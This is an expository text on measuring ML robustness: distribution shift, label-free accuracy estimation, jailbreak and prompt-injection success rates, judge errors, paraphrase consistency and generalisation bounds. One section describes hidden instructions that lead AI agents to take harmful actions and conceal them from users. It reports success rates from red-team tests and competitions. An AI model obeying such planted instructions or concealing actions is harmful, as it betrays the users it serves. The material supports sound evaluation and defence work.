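Adding a second predictor raised r² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. An extra predictor can't worsen the fit on the models used in the regression, so results on other models are more convincing. For LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

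The web-trained models can still have an advantage when the value is near zero. With ImageNet as the only reference, the downloaded models exceeded the baseline by 39 points on sketches. Shi and colleagues showed that the models' accuracy on LAION images predicts most of this gain, so there is no need to assume that the training method adds resistance to shift. But anyone who needs to classify sketches benefits from the higher accuracy, whatever explains it. Fang and colleagues trace the advantage to the training images, which is compatible with Shi and colleagues' choice of a measure that no longer counts it as robustness.

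The method with two references requires the evaluator to know each model's training data, which companies often keep private, and to have a test set from each source. A model trained on much of the web may also have seen images like those in the "shifted" test set, which makes the shift smaller for that model than for others. For models that all trained on one dataset, Shi and colleagues recommend keeping the single reference as well. A figure for effective robustness is hard to interpret if readers don't know the reference models, the reference test sets and the shifted data.

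### When accuracy on the line fails

The close relation between clean and shifted accuracy became known as accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found it in variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in satellite and wildlife images, and in a synthetic task about object position. It held across architectures, training set sizes and training lengths. The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue slides of Camelyon17.

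A developer without shifted data can pick the model with the highest clean accuracy if models that are more accurate on clean data are also more accurate under the shift. If that relation fails, the chosen model may be the least accurate one on shifted data.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified wrong labels in the training data combined with features irrelevant to the task as one cause of failure. A network has to memorise the wrong labels to reach zero training error, and it can use the irrelevant features to do so. This may do little harm on familiar data, but when a shift changes those features, the weights on them start to matter.

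A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose it has a score of 0.5 on some input, and 300 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.02. If a shift lowers each of these features by 0.1 on average, the score falls by 300 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average, which typically flips the label. With 100 such features, the score would fall by only 0.2 and the label would typically survive. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general bound for this situation. If k is the number of irrelevant features in use, their weights have sizes between τ and M, the shift works against them by an average of γ, σ bounds the random variation of the shift in each feature, and C is the largest positive score, then

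probability that a positive label flips ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The bound applies when τγk is at least C, where τ is a weight, unrelated to relative robustness. In the example with 300 features, if C is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the probability is at least 98%.

In an experiment with satellite images, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on data in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had fitted all the corrupted training labels, those with higher clean accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. In an experiment with coloured digits, the relation was likewise positive at low noise and negative at high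 noise.

More data doesn't necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of label errors a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, more data raised clean accuracy at every noise level but lowered shifted accuracy when there was noise. The noise in the satellite experiment was far higher than in most datasets, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is. A developer who knows the labels are noisy should still check the relation between clean and shifted accuracy on some shifted data before relying on it.

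Another case is provenance shift, which Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) define in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* as a change in how often each label occurs within each data source. In one of their examples, a program detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site contributed notes selected because they were likely to mention substance abuse, so the program learns to associate that site's style with a positive label. When the site switches to ordinary notes, the program overestimates how often they mention substance abuse.

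Tan and colleagues measure the association with

log α = log₁₀ [ share of positive labels in source 1 / share of positive labels in source 0 ]

The training data had log α = −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4, and the test data had log α from −1 to 1. Each source supplied half the examples, and half of all labels were positive, so in training about 20% of the examples from one source were positive and about 80% from the other. A model that used only the source to predict the label could be right 80% of the time in training. At log α = 0.6, where the two percentages swap, the same model would be right 20% of the time.

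On three collections of text from different sources, worst-group accuracy on the training mix didn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy on the reversed mix. The value of α at test time predicted worst-group accuracy well, with r² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. The first result comes from comparing five training runs of the same model that differ only in their random seed, so their accuracies on familiar data vary little and a weak correlation is unsurprising. The second comes from testing each trained model as the test mix changes, so it helps a developer predict how far a given model will degrade, but not choose between models.

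Tan and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against α before deployment, as a counterpart of the robustness-perturbation curve with the strength of the shift in place of ε. The steeper the curve, the more the model relies on the source. After deployment, monitoring α and reading the matching accuracy from the plot gives a rough estimate of current accuracy. The method needs data with known sources, and so far they have tested it only with two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. For models that fail the test, the simplest remedy worked best, which was to discard training examples until the labels were balanced within each source. This raised average worst-group accuracy on the reversed mix from 57% to 65%.

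### Several shifts at once

Most test sets represent one named shift, but a new hospital may bring different equipment and different patients together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, constructed such combinations from datasets that label several attributes of each image. They began with three basic shifts:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as colour goes with the label in the training data but not in the test data.
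- In low data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training and common in the test.
- In an unseen data shift, some values never appear in training.

For example, in a dataset of simple shape drawings, every training square may be red and every training ellipse yellow, with only orange or green backgrounds. The test then uses every combination of colours, including backgrounds the model has never seen.

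Jeon and colleagues trained or tested more than 100,000 models, using 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it caused most of the drop in accuracy and the easier ones added little. Evaluators therefore need to test the combination they expect rather than add up the drops from separate tests. None of these combinations includes an attacker who edits images that have already shifted, so measuring accuracy in that case requires running an attack on the shifted data.

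Jeon and colleagues also found that methods which help with one shift tend to help with others. This appears to conflict with the weak transfer from synthetic to natural shifts that Taori and colleagues reported, but they subtracted the improvement that clean accuracy predicts. A method that raises accuracy generally can help under many shifts and still have an effective robustness of zero. The basic shifts of Jeon and colleagues also alter the same few attributes of the same images, so they may resemble one another more than synthetic fog resembles a new set of photographs.

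Simple changes to the training images, such as random distortions, gave the best overall results, ahead of methods designed for particular shifts. Large models that classify images without further training did well on simple datasets but much worse on complex real ones. These models included GPT-4o and CLIP, so the results may not apply to the stronger models of 2026.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

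All the measures so far need correct labels for the shifted data. A hospital that installs a new scanner gets new images immediately but may wait months for reliable diagnoses. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images alone.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy on new images from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The evaluator uses familiar, labeled images to pick a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 80% and 80% of these images have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 60% of the new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

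Another method compares the predictions of several models. Two models' rate of agreement on shifted data is often linearly related to their rate of agreement on familiar data, much as accuracy on shifted data is to accuracy on familiar data. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the evaluator can use it to predict accuracy when labels are unavailable. A third approach, confidence optimal transport (COT), measures the difference between the mix of predicted labels on the new data and the mix of true labels on familiar data, and treats a large difference as a sign of errors.

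Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the rankings. They counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
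| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 |
| iWildCam (other cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (another hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond men only) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women only) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

The methods work well on the corruptions that earlier papers mostly used to test them, but poorly on several shifts that matter more in practice. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods fail on groups because networks are overconfident. A network that has learned to connect blond hair with women may label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, and a method based on confidence then counts the mistake as correct.

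The strongly negative values for COT probably have a simpler cause. The test sets for CelebA and CheXpert each contain only one true label, so a perfect model would predict that label every time. Its predictions would differ greatly from the mixed labels of the familiar data, so COT would rate it as inaccurate. COT would give a higher rating to a weak model that spread its predictions over both labels. The test sets are partly responsible for this failure, but a real change in label frequencies would cause the same error.

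High rank correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. If three models have true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, and a method estimates 80%, 85% and 90%, the rankings match perfectly although every estimate is at least 20 points too high. Such a method can help to choose between models, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use. Researchers have also tried sharpness as a predictor, which needs no data from the new source.

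Labelling a small sample is often better than relying on label-free estimates of accuracy. With 400 randomly chosen examples from the new source, the standard error of measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, regardless of the type of shift or how overconfident the model is. Once the evaluator has checked label-free estimates against such a sample, they can be used to track changes between rounds of labelling.

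## Measuring language models under attack and under rewording

Robust accuracy depends on a fixed set of labels and a distance between inputs, and language models have neither. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Researchers have not agreed on a distance between texts that reflects changes in meaning, so an evaluator can't choose a maximum distance ε and search every text within it.

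Language models' outputs are also open-ended. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model can refuse a harmful request, comply with it, or refuse and then supply part of the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives this as the reason robustness is harder to assess for language than for classification. The judge that decides which responses count as failures is usually another language model, because paying people to read every response costs too much.

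Most of the measurements below concern two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer prohibits. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. (An agent is a model that can act, for example by running code or sending messages.)

### Success per attempt and success per goal

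The usual measure for both threats is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two common definitions:

per-attempt rate = successful attempts / all attempts

per-goal rate at k = goals with at least one success in k attempts / all goals

A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as getting an agent to delete a particular file. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 1%. The per-goal rate is 10% if all ten successes were on the same goal, and 100% if there was one on each goal.

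The per-attempt rate is the right measure for an attacker who gets one try at each target. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's testing) that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, about 50 will obey. The per-goal rate is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying until something works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule that counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed. That rule suits an attacker who needs a method that works every time. An attack with a 90% chance per attempt has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

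A success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states:

- the goals, and why meeting them would be harmful
- what the attacker controls and can see
- the number of attempts per goal, and the rule for combining them
- whether the attacker adapted to this model and its defences or reused old attacks
- the model's settings, such as temperature (how random its choice of words is), and any safeguards around it
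- the judge and its error rates

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. But an average of 1% can also hide large differences between goals, and the rate then rises much less:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
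|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% on a tenth of the goals, zero on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on one goal in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real models fall between these cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. On each request the results followed the formula, so the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially. Averaged over requests, that chance shrank much more slowly for most models, because on a few requests each attempt had only a tiny chance of success.

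The spread of chances across goals therefore determines how fast the rate grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the chances on different goals. From the rate at n attempts they predict the rate at a larger number N:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) · (n/N)ᵇ

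The exponent b comes from the fit, and it is small when many goals are very hard. If the success rate is 60% at 100 attempts, the failure rate is 0.4, and with b = 0.4 the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 attempts per goal differed from the measured rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.7 percentage points on average. The simpler method of putting each goal's observed success frequency into the formula was off by 12 points, largely because it assigns zero probability to any goal with no successes in 100 attempts. The prediction applies only to the same attack, model, judge and kind of goal. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than predicted.

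Feng and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking, much as changing ε can for image models. They compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts its rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other.

### Rates reported for AI agents

Developers have begun to publish rates for several numbers of attempts. The table compares some of these rates with those the formula would give if every goal were equally hard. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic's July system card. The Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 figures are for the models without extra safeguards.

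| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | Formula with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 5, fixed set of hidden instructions | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same set | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

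In every row the rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, so some goals are harder than others. It still grows a great deal, and a reader who saw only the first column would badly underestimate a persistent attacker. The last two rows are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own model without additional safeguards and the other developers' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

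Two other results for Opus 5 have almost the same per-attempt success rate but very different per-goal rates. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, succeeding in 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. If all scenarios of each type had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios and nine of the 14 computer-use scenarios. It actually succeeded in 13 coding scenarios and one computer-use scenario. That one scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts, so its success rate was 7.5%, which is the more relevant figure for a product that resembles it. The other 13 computer-use scenarios may still be vulnerable, because 200 independent failures rule out only success chances above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

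Anthropic describes its threat model for these tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and real attackers seldom get so many attempts unnoticed. In the coding test, however, the attacker had practised against earlier models and not Opus 5, so an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better. A measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same access could achieve, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

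Results also depend on where the model works. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a web browser. Professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) wrote the browser attacks, so the browser alone may not explain the gap. Browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and 11 of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes.

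Success rates also come from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran with several developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attacker controlled one piece of outside material, could see the conversation so far, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, a program checked that the agent had taken the action, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply hid it from the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

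The success rate here also depends on whether it is calculated over attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, so small differences between models may reflect where those people spent their time.

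### When two success rates are comparable

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 4.7% in the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark rate is about nine times higher because the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, while the competition counted every attack anyone tried.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons have this defect. They hold that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each measures its own quantity accurately. They define such a quantity by a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and the rule for combining attempts.

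Huang and co-workers reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. They counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, but gave the established one only a single response. Even a 1% chance of harm per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two figures can't be used to tell which attack is better.

To find out what had made the difference, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and over 49 attempts those small chances add up. In a further test, they sampled 50 responses to each plain request,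 with no attack technique, and got at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with a slightly different judge, and most had scored below 60%. Llama 2 is an old model, but a new attack that gets 50 attempts should still have to beat 50 attempts at the plain request.

Some of the requests used to test a model may also be invalid because they aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests used by Chu and colleagues and found some that no reasonable policy would prohibit, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activity, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Helpful answers to acceptable requests are counted as successful attacks, which raises the model's attack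 success rate.

Developers' disclosures remain hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four settings and several attempt counts, OpenAI reported a single score for one setting with known attacks, and Google reported no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

### How judge errors distort a low rate

Suppose a judge flags a share t of truly harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. If the true per-attempt rate is q, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate will on average be

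reported rate = t · q + f · (1 − q)

Take a judge with t = 90% and f = 5%, which sounds respectable:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

The errors hardly matter at a true rate of 50%, but at 1% most of the reported successes are false. A tenfold drop in the true rate, from 1% to 0.1%, would lower the reported rate only from 5.9% to 5.1%. An evaluator who knows t and f can recover the true rate as (reported rate − f)/(t − f), but at low rates a small error in f makes the estimate unreliable.

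A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when an attack gets more attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and those mistakes are independent, a model that never complies will appear to have failed on 63% of goals after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that popular attacks that rely on many samples owe part of their reported success to judge errors. A program that checks whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file avoids most of this problem, which is one advantage of measuring actions rather than text.

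A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful responses 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if, for example, the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from the first model, but 76% and 16% from the second. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

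Jailbreak judges vary widely in accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several with human verdicts on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful responses that it flagged). Three general chat models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. A judge's count of successful attacks equals the true count times recall divided by precision, so the classifier's count was 17% too high, while the count from the chat model with the lowest recall was less than a tenth of the true count.

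*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had flagged all these responses as harmful, and the human labellers agreed with it on 1,437. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. The title somewhat overstates the problem, because the sample excludes the plain refusals that the first judge recognised, which are the easy cases. The finding is still serious for published attack success rates, because they count the flagged responses. The paper proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes false successes. To account for the successes the judge missed, the evaluator must also divide by recall.

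Human labels need a stated rule as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful and ignores whether the harmful instructions would work. Ignoring this is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it overstates the practical danger if many of the answers are useless.

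### Rewording without an attacker

Most people who reword a question are users phrasing it in their own way or developers putting it into a different template, not attackers. Suppose a model answers the same ten questions in two wordings, getting questions 1 and 2 wrong with wording A and questions 3 and 4 wrong with wording B.

| Measure | Value | Threat it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the wordings | 80% | Users choose a wording by chance |
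| Accuracy with the worse wording | 80% | Circumstance fixes one wording for every question |
| Range of accuracy between wordings | 0 points | A developer changes the template |
| Questions answered correctly in both wordings | 60% | An adversary picks the worse wording for each question |
| Questions on which the result differs | 40% | Two users ask the same thing differently |

The first three measures do not show that the model's success on four of the ten questions depends on the wording. The fourth measure is also the right one when there is no adversary but every user must get a correct answer. It can fall but not rise as the evaluator adds wordings, so it means little without the number of wordings.

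Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but the share of questions that switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%. Models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, which suggests they had the knowledge but did not retrieve it reliably.

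Paraphrasing sometimes lowers average accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measured drops of 6 to 10 percentage points on school science questions, though only for two small models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks and found that paraphrasing changed their accuracy but left their ranking largely the same. Scores on the original wording are therefore a fair guide to which model is better, but they are less reliable for predicting how often a model will be right in use.

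Some of the apparent fragility comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a language model graded the answers, accuracy varied much less between templates and the models' rankings were more consistent. This is compatible with the evidence against judges of harmfulness, because checking an answer against a known solution is usually easier. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong before concluding that the model is fragile. The evaluator should also check the paraphrases, since a change in meaning may change the correct answer.

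*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Cao and co-workers in which even strong models did substantially worse on the worst of several equivalent prompts. It was often impossible to predict which prompt would be worst, so a developer can't avoid the problem by learning which phrasings to forbid, and a test with a handful of paraphrases will probably miss the worst one.

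A consistency score is useful only alongside accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) calculates a model's accuracy on three versions of each question, takes the standard deviation across the versions, averages it over all questions, and reports minus the base-2 logarithm of the result. An average deviation of 0.125 gives a score of 3, and halving the deviation raises the score to 4. A model that gets every version of every question wrong has an average deviation of zero, so it receives an infinite score, the best possible.

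The same measures work for translations, but the threat model differs because a user who gets a poor answer can rephrase the question but may not be able to ask it in another language. For someone who speaks only Swahili, the relevant figure is accuracy in Swahili. The lowest accuracy over all supported languages is a form of worst-group accuracy.

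## Complexity measures and the generalisation gap

A network will receive inputs that were not in its training set even if nobody attacks it and its data source never changes. In this threat model, ordinary generalisation, the new examples are drawn at random from the same source as the training data. The usual measure of how much worse the network performs on them is the generalisation gap, which is the error on new examples minus the error on the training data. If a network misclassifies 0.5% of its training images and 8% of new ones, the gap is 7.5 percentage points.

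Accuracy on held-out examples, which developers keep out of training, directly measures performance under this threat. With 10,000 randomly drawn held-out examples, the measured error is within 1.6 percentage points of the true error at 99% confidence, regardless of the network's size or training. This guarantee no longer holds if developers also use those examples to choose the network, because the best of many candidates probably scored well partly by luck.

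A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data, and a lower value is supposed to indicate a smaller generalisation gap. Researchers want such measures partly to explain why networks with millions of weights, which can memorise random labels, usually work on new data. Held-out accuracy does not explain this. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls it a sharp estimate that is "essentially silent" as a theory. A good enough measure could also guarantee a low error from the training data alone, which would free every labelled example for training, or help a developer choose between networks without held-out labels.

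### What each measure penalises

The simplest measure is the parameter count, the number of weights, which penalises size. Other measures penalise large weights in different ways:

- parameter norm = √(sum of all squared weights)
- spectral product = product over layers of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input
- path norm = √(sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights on that path)

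The stretching factor is the layer's spectral norm, and the product of these norms across layers is the loose Lipschitz bound from the discussion of certificates. This product penalises networks whose output might change quickly as the input changes. The path norm penalises large weights only where they follow one another along a path.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers, and each layer simply multiplies the two numbers by its own two weights:

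| Network | First layer | Second layer | Parameter norm | Spectral product | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.2 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 9.1 |
| C | 30, 10 | 0.1, 0.3 | 31.6 | 9 | 4.2 |

Each of the three networks has four weights. A and C compute the same function, which triples both inputs, but C's parameter norm is seven times as large as A's. B multiplies one input by 9, and the path norm is the only measure that differs between A and B.

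Norms also need to take account of the margin, the correct label's lead over the best wrong one. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 and changes no label, so *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) warns that a bound based on the raw margin is invalid. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that divides the norms by the margin. For ordinary networks, leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for confidence, it is

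test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + ‖X‖ · R / (γn)

R = (product of sᵢ) · (sum of (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

In this bound, n is the number of training examples, ‖X‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all their inputs taken together, sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is a second norm of the same layer's weights. The bound is larger for a network whose output can change quickly with its input but which separates the training labels by only a small margin.

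As evidence, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by R they were clearly smaller for the random labels. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) reports a similar success for a score that measures how differently the classes use a layer's connections. For one ImageNet network, the score was 0.365 with true labels and 0.012 with shuffled ones. These tests are easy because a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new data, whereas developers need to compare networks that all work fairly well.

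PAC-Bayes bounds take a different approach and apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. The analyst fixes one distribution of weights before seeing the data and centres another on the trained weights, and the bound grows with the distance between the two. A common version, with the first distribution centred on zero, is

PAC-Bayes measure = √[(‖w‖² / (4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n]

‖w‖ is the parameter norm, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and σ is the most noise that can be added to the weights before average training error exceeds 10%. The measure therefore penalises weights that are large relative to the noise they tolerate, so it is closely related to sharpness.

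With ‖w‖ = 100, σ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, the measure is about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 4.5 guarantees nothing. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues observed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) that almost all existing bounds were too loose to guarantee anything on the tasks of the time. Researchers therefore mostly test whether the measures rank networks correctly.

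### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, use the word "robust" for a property of learning algorithms. Divide all possible labelled examples into K groups, without looking at the training data. The algorithm is robust if, whenever a new example falls into the same group as a training example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most t. (Xu and Mannor write ε for t, but it limits a difference in loss, not a change to an input.) If M is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

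gap between test loss and training loss ≤ t + M · √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n]

With 1,000 groups, 50,000 training examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most t + 0.17. But images need far more groups. Classifying each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image as just dark or bright creates 2³⁰⁷² groups, which makes the bound useless. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives a much stronger bound for data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

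Algorithmic robustness does not protect against an attacker. In one of Xu and Mannor's examples, an algorithm divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell its most common training label. Two examples with the same true label in the same cell always have the same loss, so t is zero. Yet a tiny change can move an input near the edge of a cell into the next one and change its predicted label.

Xu and Mannor also proved that a weaker property, which compares only average losses, holds exactly when the algorithm generalises. "Robust" in this weaker sense means that the generalisation gap disappears as the training set grows, and a network can meet that standard with zero accuracy under attack. The stronger property, with its fixed groups, isn't necessary for generalisation. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that an algorithm without it may still produce a model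 that generalises well.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Before 2019, papers that proposed a complexity measure usually tested it on a handful of networks. Jiang and colleagues compared about 40 measures on 2,187 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (how often training switches off random units) and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Repeats and a second dataset brought the number of networks above 10,000. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted the generalisation gap.

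Each measure was scored with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of networks, the measure gets +1 if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. τ is the average over all pairs, so a measure that orders three-quarters of them correctly has τ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

A high τ can be misleading. A measure that ranks networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would have scored 0.362 in this experiment. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged over the groups and the seven settings. This average, which they call Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

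| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound, similar to Bartlett and colleagues' | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 / margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

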